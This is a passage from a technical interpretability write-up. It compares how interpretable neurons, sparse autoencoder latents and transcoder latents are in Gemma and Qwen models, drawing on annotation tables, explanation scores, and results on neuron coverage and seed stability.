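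Ye and colleagues had a human annotator rate 50 units of each kind from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B without knowing where each unit came from. The annotator separated surface patterns, such as a particular word, from broader concepts.

| Units | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Ten most active neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE on MLP output | 6 | 9 | 35 |
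| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

The transcoder had the most interpretable units, 27 out of 50, but most of its lead came from surface patterns. Only one annotator judged the units, and the transcoder's lead of 18 percentage points over the ten most active neurons has a standard error of about 10. Automated explanation scores were closer, at 0.790 for the transcoder, 0.782 for the SAE and 0.772 for the ten most active neurons. Neurons scored 0.710 without pruning, so much of the usual gap between neurons and learned latents may come from comparing dense units with sparse ones.

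Some latents that match no neuron are still useful for describing text. Ye and colleagues examined about 50 transcoder latents that matched no neuron and about 50 neurons that matched no latent, and saw a clear pattern in 20 of the latents but only 9 of the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe a neuron in Gemma 3 4B that fires on both "red" and "transparent". Their transcoder has latents that respond only to "red", and a weighted sum of four neurons' output directions approximates the decoder of one of these latents with a cosine similarity of 0.85. Transcoder latents also detect two-word phrases that single neurons don't. However, a latent's clear meaning doesn't establish that the model computes with it.

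### Mixture-of-experts models and another look at SAEs

The case for neurons may be stronger in mixture-of-experts models, which have many more of them. A layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, so a transcoder with 262,144 latents has about two latents per neuron, or one per signed neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder of this size, and its neuron features covered only 25.6% of the neurons. They advise against transcoders with fewer than four latents per neuron, which in practice rules out most transcoders for such models.

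They also suggest that SAEs on MLP outputs might be a better basis for attribution graphs than transcoders, because SAEs may copy fewer neurons. They haven't tested this by building such graphs. In two SAEs trained on the same Gemma 3 4B layer with different seeds, 4.4% of latents matched a neuron's output direction at a looser threshold of 0.5, and these produced 19.2% of the activations. Only 4.8% of the SAE latents reappeared in the second run, compared with about 8% for a TopK transcoder of the same width. Three-quarters of the SAE latents that reappeared were again neuron features. An SAE would also bring back the problem that links between latents on either side of an MLP layer change with the input.
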